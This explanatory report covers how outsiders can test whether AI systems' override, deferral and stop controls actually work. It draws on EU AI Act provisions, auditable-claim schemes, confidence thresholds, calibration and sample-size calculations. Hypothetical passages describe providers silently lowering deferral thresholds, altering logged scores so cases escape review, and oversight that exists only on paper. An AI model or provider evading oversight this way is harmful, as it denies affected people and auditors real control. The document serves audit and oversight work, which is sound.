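# Testing from outside whether AI override and deferral controls work

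## What these controls do and what an outsider can see

Override and deferral controls let people take a decision back from an AI system or keep the system from making it. Companies that use AI to grant loans, screen job applicants or send email often promise such controls. They say that the system passes doubtful cases to a person, that staff can reverse its decisions, that somebody can switch it off, and that a log records what happens. The people with the most reason to check these promises usually cannot look inside the system, so they have to judge it by its inputs and outputs.

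The provider is the organisation that builds or runs the system and makes the claim about its controls. A tester is anyone who checks that claim from outside, such as a researcher, regulator, customer, journalist or hired auditor. Many testers have at best black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, code, settings or internal records.

There are three kinds of control. In deferral, the system declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or another model. In an override, a person changes or cancels the system's decision. A stop control is any button, command or procedure meant to halt a running system in a safe state. Logs support all three but are not controls themselves. In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) distinguish between the control that a policy states, the mechanism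 that carries it out and the evidence that the mechanism operated. They warn that a highly documented process can still be ineffective.

A hypothetical lender has built its own model for consumer loans. For each application, the model returns a decision to approve or refuse, with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is at least 0.90, the lender issues the decision without review; otherwise, the application goes to a loan officer. Officers can also reopen and reverse any decision the model made alone, and a duty manager can halt the model, after which new applications wait for staff. The lender logs every decision. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, so if the model decides 8,000 of 10,000 applications a month, its coverage is 80%.

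### One application along the control path

The control path runs from the event that should trigger a control, through the hand-over or halt, to its effect and its record. Suppose somebody applies to borrow €12,000 at 14:02 on a Tuesday, through the website of a kitchen retailer that offers the lender's credit to its buyers. The retailer is the lender's business customer. It sends each application through a programming interface and gets a status back.

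The model returns "refuse" with a confidence of 0.71, which is below the 0.90 threshold, so the trigger should fire. It will not fire if the lender has lowered the threshold to 0.60 without telling anyone. It will also miss cases the model often gets wrong if the model reports a confidence of 0.95 for them. Loring and Baptista point out that a control without a reliable trigger works only for the cases the organisation identifies.

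The application is next handed over to an officer's queue. An officer who gets only the word "refuse" and an unexplained score may have no basis for disagreeing. The queue can also have a time limit after which the model's answer stands by default, so an application can be handed over without anyone ever acting on it.

At 16:40 an officer reads the file and approves the loan. This is the human decision, and in this case it is an override. An officer with several hundred files to clear by the end of the day has the same formal power but will rarely use it. Nominal oversight is a human check that exists on paper but rarely or never changes an outcome.

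The officer's approval still has to take effect. If the software that sends letters and releases money keeps using the model's original answer, the applicant gets a refusal despite the override. And if the refusal letter had already left at 14:03, the officer's review at 16:40 could only correct a mistake. Loring and Baptista treat review after the event as a different control from approval in advance.

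The record comes last, for example as a log entry with the time, the confidence, the officer's name and the outcome. The entry may be missing or false, or it may accurately record a check that took the officer only four seconds.

A halt follows much the same sequence. A sudden jump in refusals triggers an alarm, the duty manager decides to stop the model, and the command reaches it. Automatic letters then stop, including those for half-processed applications, and the log records the time they stopped.

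### Who can see which step

| Step | Applicant | Business customer (the retailer) | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No | Only if the interface returns the score or a "referred" status | Through the lender's documentation and logs |
| Hand-over | At most a delay | Status and waiting time | Queue records, if the lender keeps them |
| Human decision | No | No | The officer's log entry, but not what the officer understood |
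| Effect | Yes, for one case | Yes, for every application it sent, if the interface reports outcomes | Yes, on request |
| Record | No | Only if the contract provides for it | Yes, as the lender wrote it |

The applicant has one input and one output, so there is almost nothing to compare. European law will give the applicant a little more information. The EU AI Act (2024) distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer, the business that uses it; the invented lender is both. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 26* requires a deployer to tell people when its system makes or assists decisions about them in listed areas. *Article 86* entitles a person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the decision's main elements. Neither article gives the applicant the log or the threshold.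 The European consumer organisation BEUC complains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people facing such decisions cannot tell why they were made or whether they were fair, and so cannot challenge them.

The retailer is better placed because it sees thousands of cases. It can compare the waiting times of referred and unreferred applications and, with the lender's agreement, could send test applications whose right answer it knows. This is black-box access in the strict sense, since the retailer sees the inputs and outputs but not the steps between them.

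A regulator can see more than other outsiders. Under the rule reproduced in Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke's commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024), the national financial supervisor is the responsible authority for regulated financial institutions. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such authorities get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, as far as their task requires it. However, the lender will have written most of what its supervisor reads. Source code is harder to get. Under *Article 74*, the authority must give reasons, must need the code to assess whether the system conforms, and must first have exhausted the tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

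### From a slogan to a testable claim

The claim "A person approves every external email" does not specify which emails it covers, since when, what counts as approval, or whose records would show it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only when it specifies four things: a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and a decision rule. The tester must be able to obtain the records, and the parties must agree on all four before anyone reaches a verdict. In the table below, the middle column condenses Zhao's rewriting of the email claim, and the right-hand column does the same for the lender.

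| Element | "A person approves every external email" | "An officer decides every uncertain application" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve, before sending, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment | Credit policy 4, version 2: an officer must decide each application with confidence below 0.90 before any letter goes out |
| Scope and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Applications from the retailer, 1–31 March 2026 |
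| Records and writers | The agent's log; the log of the server that issues permissions; the mail gateway's delivery log | The model's log; the officers' case log; the dispatch list of an outside mailing firm |
| Decision rule | The gateway's log shows which emails went out; each needs a matching permission | The dispatch list shows which letters went out; each one in scope needs an earlier officer's decision |

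Who wrote a record matters because the record is only as trustworthy as its writer and anyone who could have changed it. Each column includes at least one independent record, meaning a record of the same events written by a party the provider's system does not control. Without the advance decision rule, a provider faced with an awkward email could argue afterwards that a click in a chat window had counted as approval. Zhao adapts the scheme from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether those criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable, and a statement such as "Our agent is safe" fails at that stage.

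Zhao's rewritten email claim covers less than the slogan did, because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch. A good result for March therefore does not show that the slogan is true.

Another weakness of the lender's version is that only the model's own log shows which applications scored below 0.90. If the lender's software writes 0.93 where the model returned 0.71, the application drops out of scope and nobody notices. A tester can avoid this by defining the scope through something the retailer sees, such as every application returned with the status "referred". The new claim no longer covers applications that the model should have referred and did not, but it uses a list that the lender cannot edit.

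Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met the policy:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one authenticated action within the scope violated the policy. Where the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conformed.
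- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then has to name the record that would have settled the matter.

Suppose the retailer's list shows an application referred at 14:02:05, and the mailing firm's list shows a refusal sent at 14:02:07. These timestamps alone do not contradict the claim, because it requires only that an officer made the decision. No officer could read a loan file in two seconds, but one might have clicked "refuse" without reading it. To show a contradiction, the tester also needs the officers' complete case log for that afternoon, with no decision on this application in it. The claim is then contradicted, however well the other applications went. If the lender has lost the log for that hour, the verdict on this application is undecidable. The tester should report the loss separately as a finding about record-keeping, since it does not show that the lender broke its policy.

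One exception is enough to disprove the claim because it contains the word "every", but a sample without exceptions cannot prove it while some cases remain unchecked. If a share *p* of referred applications bypasses the officers, a tester who draws *n* of them at random sees no bypass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a bypass rate of 1% and a sample of 200, that is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With a sample of 500, it falls below 1%. A large enough sample with no bypasses can therefore make frequent bypassing implausible.

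The calculation also assumes that the bypassed application is on the list from which the tester draws. If the lender supplies the list and has left it off, a larger sample does not help, and Zhao proves under an explicit model that records written only by the audited party can never justify the verdict "supported". (The method itself is still a proposal. Zhao demonstrates it on invented records and did not test it on a running agent.)

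### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers logs, and Article 14 covers human oversight. Both apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

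- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

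The law therefore covers both override and stop controls, but not deferral. The article does not require a system to pass uncertain cases to anyone, so the lender's 0.90 threshold is a voluntary commitment. The article also addresses what overseers are able to do, but sets no rate at which they should catch errors. Article 26 adds only that deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

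Compliance with human oversight requirements is hard to test, as Langer, Lazar and Baum argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the oversight officers were trained. This is cheap but may miss whether oversight works. Researchers can instead watch officers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but this is expensive and the results may not apply to other workplaces. They add that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

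The European Commission's *Article 12* text is less detailed. It requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The systems must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale and to monitoring by the deployer. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not mention confidence scores, thresholds or officers' names for lenders. Article 26 generally requires deployers to keep logs they control for at least six months, and requires financial institutions to keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

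None of this binds the lender yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were late. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the lender's, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The delay covers Articles 12, 14 and 26 and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not itself delayed, but it depends on that classification, so a person refused a loan in 2026 can hardly count on it.

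The amended Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private lender that starts using its model in November 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged could go on making loan decisions for years without falling under either article.

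## How a confidence threshold decides when to defer

The lender's 0.90 threshold is an example of selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and leaves the rest to somebody else. Each answer has a score that should reflect how likely the answer is to be right, and the software releases it only if the score reaches the threshold.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the classic rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, who assigned a cost to each error and each rejection. The best strategy is then to reject a case when the expected cost of answering it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a wrong decision costs €1,000 and a referral costs €50, the model should refer every case on which it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

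Such penalties are often hard to set. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described the choice of when to defer as a trade-off between how many cases a classifier answers and how accurate it is on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this approach to deep neural networks. Franc and colleagues proved that fixing a penalty, a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases answered leads to the same kind of rule, which answers a case when its expected error is below a cut-off and rejects it otherwise.

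Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers case *x* and 0 if it defers, and let *ℓ* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E standing for the average over all cases the system will meet, Geifman and El-Yaniv define:

- coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]
- selective risk = E[*ℓ* × *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

On a test set with known answers, coverage is the share of cases answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from lax to strict.

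### A thousand insurance claims

Suppose an insurer's model decides whether a policy covers a claim, and senior assessors have settled the right answer for 1,000 past claims.

| Threshold | Claims answered | Errors among them | Selective risk | Claims deferred | Errors the model would have made on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 200 | 56 |
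| 0.9 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 400 | 74 |

At 0.9 the selective risk is an eighth of what it was without deferral. But that figure leaves out the 400 claims that somebody else now has to decide. The error rate that customers experience is

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error rate.

The model would have been wrong on 74 of the 400 deferred claims, or 18.5%. Deferring at a threshold of 0.9 therefore helps only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 18.5% of those same claims.

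| Threshold | Total errors if reviewers err on 5% | Total errors if reviewers err on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (8.0%) | 80 (8.0%) |
| 0.8 | 24 + 10 = 34 (3.4%) | 24 + 30 = 54 (5.4%) |
| 0.9 | 6 + 20 = 26 (2.6%) | 6 + 60 = 66 (6.6%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers selective risk, but it reduces total errors only when the reviewers are good enough. It hands them another 200 claims, on which the model would have made 18 errors, or 9%, so reviewers who err more often than that add mistakes. An insurer could truthfully advertise "99% accuracy on automated decisions" while 6.6% of all the decisions its customers receive are wrong.

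The reviewers' error rate also has to be measured on deferred claims. These are usually harder, so a rate measured on ordinary claims will tend to be too low.

### Good calibration is not good ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and weight each gap by the band's share of the cases:

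ECE = sum over all bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The insurer's claims can be split into three confidence bands: 0.9 or above, 0.8 up to 0.9, and below 0.8. The model was right on 99%, 91% and 72% of them, respectively. If its average confidence was 0.96, 0.86 and 0.70, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.032. This error is small, and the model's confidence is slightly below its accuracy in each band.

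A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not by itself make a threshold useful. A model that reports 0.92 for every claim and is right on 92% of them has an ECE of zero. But it would answer everything at a threshold of 0.9 and defer everything at 0.95, and no threshold would separate its good answers from its bad ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this kind of constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to show why calibration alone is not enough.

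Scores can also be badly calibrated and still rank claims well. If the insurer's software halved every score, the ECE would rise to about 0.48, but a threshold of 0.45 would select the same 600 claims that 0.9 selected before. More generally, Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Calibration lets people read a threshold as a probability, but the number of errors the threshold catches at a given coverage depends on the ranking. Calibration alone therefore cannot fix ranking errors, a point that Rabanser (2025) develops in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on selective prediction.

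The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The insurer's three bands alone give an AUROC of about 0.84, counting ties as half.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the two properties pulling apart in small Qwen2.5 models. They compared the confidence a model stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how well a score separates cases with different success rates. After calibration, the stated confidence mostly stayed near the models' average accuracy of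 28%, much as a forecaster can stay calibrated by predicting the historical average every day. A provider that advertises only a low calibration error has therefore not shown that its threshold catches mistakes. (It may also have lowered some scores deliberately, which is a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

### Who receives the deferred case

Chow's rule treats a rejection as a fixed cost. In practice the receiver can also be wrong, and Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, builds that into the threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the receiver answers correctly, *γ* the cost of handing over and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. Once the model has finished its own answer, it should hand over when its probability of being right is below

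*q* − *γ* / *L*.

With the values used above, a hand-over counts as 0.05 of an error. If the receiver is always right, the threshold is 0.95, as under Chow's rule. It falls to 0.90 if the receiver is right 95% of the time, and to 0.80 if the receiver is right 85% of the time.

Calibration matters here because the formula requires a true probability. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are right 95% of the time, so it sets its threshold to 0.90. The 200 claims with scores from 0.8 up to 0.9 then go to review. This costs €10,000 but saves only €8,000, because the reviewers make 10 errors where the model would have made 18. The insurer loses money because the model was right on 91% of those claims, just above the threshold, even though its scores were below 0.90. Choosing the threshold by comparing costs on labelled claims would have avoided this loss.

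The formula also assumes that the receiver is equally reliable on every case. Learning to defer, an approach Shen credits to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), drops that assumption. The developer trains the deferral rule, and often the model with it, on examples that include the human expert's decisions. The resulting rule can leave a claim with the model when the model's confidence is only 75%, if reviewers get such claims right 60% of the time, and send reviewers a claim at 93% that they almost always get right. However, the developer needs expert decisions for training and has to retrain the system.

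A confidence threshold fitted to experts' past decisions also needs those decisions to stay representative. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose skill changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts whose queues fill up. If a provider fitted the threshold to rested reviewers with short queues, it may defer the wrong cases once reviewers are tired and queues are long.

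A model can also defer to another model. In a cascade, a cheap language model answers first, and if its confidence is below a threshold, it passes the query to a more expensive one. Shaikh credits FrugalGPT with introducing learned cascades of this kind. A router, such as RouteLLM, instead picks a model before any model answers.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine kinds of deferral score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

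Bouchard also derives why a score that ranks well can still be a poor guide to escalation. For a model that is right on a share *π* of queries, define

Γ = *π* × (1 − *π*) × (AUROC − 0.5),

where the AUROC measures how well the first model's score predicts whether *that* model is right. In a two-model cascade, the average accuracy gain over escalating the same number of queries at random equals Γ for the first model minus Γ for the second. Say the first model is right on 70% of queries and its score has an AUROC of 0.8, so that its Γ is 0.063. If the score is unrelated to the second model's mistakes, the second Γ is zero and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. Now suppose the second model is right on 85% of queries but stumbles over the same hard ones, and the score predicts its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.8 too. The gain drops to about 2.5 points, since many of the escalated queries are ones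 that the second model also gets wrong.

The same reasoning applies to people. If an insurer's reviewers find the same claims difficult as the model does, a model that defers using a good confidence score will send them claims they cannot decide well.

### Confidence that models state in words

A language model computes a probability for each token, or word fragment, it writes, but many commercial services do not release them. Anyone with black-box access can still ask the model how confident it is. In 2026 researchers tested this stated confidence on many models and found that its quality varied enormously.

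ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly reported 25% each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

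Cacioli (2026) tested something closer to a real deferral rule in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*. Twenty models each answered 524 questions and chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli then measured accuracy on the answers each model was most confident about.

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Change on the most confident 80% | Change on the most confident 50% | AUROC |
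|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | +3.9 points | +5.0 points | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | +3.3 points | +4.6 points | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | +0.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | −3.6 points | −14.3 points | 0.031 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC of the 20 models, but it was still well below the invented insurer's 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly every answer, and the few it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and only 25.3% of those it kept. A reversal this large may mean that the model misread the question format, but a deferral system that relied on its choices would have sent mostly correct answers to reviewers and released mostly wrong ones.

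Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well in one study and very badly in the other. The questions differed, but how each study asked for confidence probably mattered too. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet when they could pass, they passed on more than a quarter of those questions. A tester studying a provider's threshold therefore has to measure confidence the way the provider's system does, because the tester's own prompt may measure something else.

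Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, the rating mostly predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. A system can therefore defer exactly the cases it rates as doubtful and still release many wrong answers that it rated with high confidence.

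Calibration also varies by language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several confidence signals across seven languages. Numerical stated confidence was the worst calibrated, and calibration was better in English than in the other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence in African languages on a multiple-choice benchmark, against 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. If a provider tuned its threshold on English cases, the control may work differently for customers who write in other languages.

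When confidence is measured also matters, especially for routers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence is generally more informative after a model has solved a problem than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.500 (chance level) before solving to 0.791 after.

Further training can improve a model's stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded calibration did not fix this pattern, because the models hardly ever tried a low number and so could not learn when to use one. The researchers then first trained a model on examples spread evenly over the whole scale, which improved both calibration and ranking under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Developers have replaced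 many of the models in these studies, so the individual scores go out of date quickly.

### Certifying a threshold

A provider that has labelled cases can go beyond reporting an observed error rate and prove a limit on it. Suppose the insurer wants to promise a selective risk of at most 5%. At threshold 0.8 it saw 24 errors in 800 answers, or 3.0%, but it may have been lucky. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows for luck by asking how high the true error rate could be before so good a result became improbable. For *k* errors in *n* answers and a permitted failure probability *δ*, it is the rate *b* that solves

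sum for *j* = 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true rate is *b*. With *δ* = 5%, the insurer's bound is about 4.2%, so it could certify the threshold.

The bound is exact, meaning it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof that it applies here. If the cases are independent draws from one population, each answered case is wrong with probability equal to the true selective risk, so the number of errors among the answered cases follows a binomial distribution.

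So far the insurer has tested a single threshold, fixed in advance. If it tries 20 and keeps the one it likes best, it has 20 chances to be misled by luck. The simplest correction is to divide *δ* by the number of thresholds tried, which gives each a failure probability of 0.25% instead of 5%.

| Threshold | Observed selective risk | Bound for one threshold | Bound after trying 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
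| 0.8 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The insurer can now certify a threshold of 0.9 but not 0.8, so it has to send 400 claims to reviewers instead of 200. A provider that doesn't disclose how many thresholds it tried can make the lower one look certified.

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of tries low with an algorithm that repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, so about 5,000 labelled images require only 13 tries. They applied it to an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier with the resulting threshold answered 78.6% of fresh test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

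*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes another method, in which the provider fixes the order of the thresholds beforehand, tests them one by one, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full *δ* instead of dividing it among the thresholds. The insurer could certify 0.8 this way if every threshold before it had passed.

Omitting the safety margin increases coverage, but the threshold can then miss its risk target. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a published method that picks the loosest threshold whose errors in the calibration data satisfy a limit derived from the target. They constructed an exact counterexample in which this method misses the target on new cases, even on average. One reason is that selective risk does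 not always fall as the threshold rises, so a loose threshold can pass by chance.

Certificates are hard to earn with weak scores and small samples. Shen tried to certify stated confidence for 11 small language models on two sets of questions, grade-school science and common misconceptions, with 200 labelled questions for each set. At a maximum risk of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set got a certificate, and at 10% none did. Gemma 3 12B failed to get one for science even though it answered 89% of the science test questions correctly. With 200 questions and a correction for every threshold tried, the bound can lie far above the observed error rate. (An outside tester who wants to compute the same bound faces the same demand for labelled cases.)

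A certificate also holds only for cases like those in the calibration data. Shen took thresholds that kept the risk within 20% on science questions and reused them on the questions about misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong.

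## Testing deferral with labelled cases

The insurer could calculate its selective risk because it had the model's answer to every claim. An outsider sees only what the insurer sends back. Suppose the insurer advertises "under 1% error on automatic decisions", and a broker that submits its clients' claims through the insurer's interface wants to check this. The broker can send in claims whose right answers it already knows and count the mistakes. (It needs the insurer's permission, since submitting invented claims could otherwise be fraud.)

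### Running the test

The broker first has to turn the slogan into a statement that a test result could contradict, as Zhao's scheme requires. It might write, "In March, version 4.2 of the system wrongly decides fewer than 1% of the household claims under €5,000 that it decides without a person." The broker also fixes the number of test claims and the pass mark in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding claims until it got whichever verdict it wanted.

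A test also has to define what counts as a deferral, and the definition can greatly change the result. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, gave five small open models simulated clinic tasks with four possible actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain, or escalate to a person. When the right action was to escalate, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time, abstained 12% of the time and escalated 10% of the time. Its deferral rate in these cases would be 92% if a tester counted every action except answering, but 10% if the tester counted only escalation.

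Next the broker collects claims that the insurer has not seen, because the system may do better on claims the insurer used to train its model or set its threshold. The broker could take claims its clients made to other insurers, remove the names and adapt the claims to this insurer's policy wording. Two experienced assessors then decide each claim independently, and a third settles any disagreement. In the clinic study, a single author wrote the reference answers, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with one person's judgement.

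Mistakes in the reference answers matter a lot when the claimed error rate is this low. If the pass mark is zero errors, a faultless system fails if one reference answer is wrong. The broker should therefore have the assessors recheck every apparent error. They should also recheck a random sample of the claims on which the system and the reference answer agreed, because rechecking only the apparent errors can only help the insurer.

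The mix of claims must resemble what the insurer normally receives, because selective risk depends on how hard the claims are. The claims must also be independent of each other, so 50 claims in six wordings each do not count as 300. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues built 400 test episodes from 40 handwritten scenarios, but calculated their margins of error from the 32 scenarios in the test portion, not from its 320 episodes.

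The broker then submits the claims through its ordinary channel over several weeks and saves each response with the time it arrived. It marks each claim as automatic or deferred and compares the automatic decisions with the reference answers. If the system decides 300 of 500 claims itself and gets three wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1.0%.

### How many claims it takes

When the sample contains no errors, the binomial bound reduces to the calculation used earlier for bypassed loan applications. At a true error rate of 1%, the chance of an error-free sample, 0.99^*n*, first drops below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 automatic decisions without an error support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. At 60% coverage, this takes about 500 claims. The number of automatic decisions varies by chance, so a broker that wants to be fairly sure of reaching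 299 should prepare about 530.

If the broker wants to allow for a few errors, it has to plan a larger test from the start:

| Errors allowed | Automatic decisions needed | Submissions at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 500 |
| 1 | 473 | about 790 |
| 2 | 628 | about 1,050 |
| 3 | 773 | about 1,290 |

Three errors in 299 decisions look like a 1% error rate, but the upper bound is about 2.6%, so the result does not support the claim. It does not refute it either. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make seven or more errors in 299 decisions only about 3% of the time, so seven errors would be good evidence against the insurer. Anything from one to six errors leaves the claim undecided. (The insurer's own data do not support the advertisement either, since the bound at a threshold of 0.9 was 2.0%.)

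The zero-error test often fails providers whose claims are true. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 decisions without an error. Testing 773 decisions and allowing three errors raises its chance of passing to about 46%.

Stricter claims require many more test cases. To support "under 0.1%", the broker would need 2,995 automatic decisions without an error, or about 5,000 submissions. Low coverage also increases the number of submissions needed. If the insurer decided only 20% of submissions automatically, even the 1% claim would take about 1,500.

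### Subgroups

A good overall result can hide a group of customers for whom the control works badly. Suppose 75 of the broker's 500 claims are in Polish and the system decides 45 of them itself, all correctly. The upper bound on its error rate for Polish claims is 6.4%. To bring that bound down to 1%, the broker needs 299 automatic decisions on Polish claims, all correct.

Coverage can also differ between groups, and not always in the expected direction. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of small and larger models on reading comprehension, topic classification and difficult reasoning questions, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They ranked the small model's answers in all four languages by confidence and passed the least confident half to the larger model. Across the nine combinations of task and model pair, the difference in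 escalation rate between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points.

The rule mainly disadvantaged English speakers. On average, it escalated 44% of English questions, compared with 51–53% of questions in the other languages. When the researchers escalated the same share in every language, accuracy in English rose from 61.1% to 62.5%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

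On the reasoning questions, confidence was nearly useless for choosing what to escalate. Of the fifth of answers the small models were most confident in, 63% to 86% were wrong. A tester therefore needs both coverage and selective risk for each group, since a system with high coverage may be confidently wrong and one with low coverage may be right to defer.

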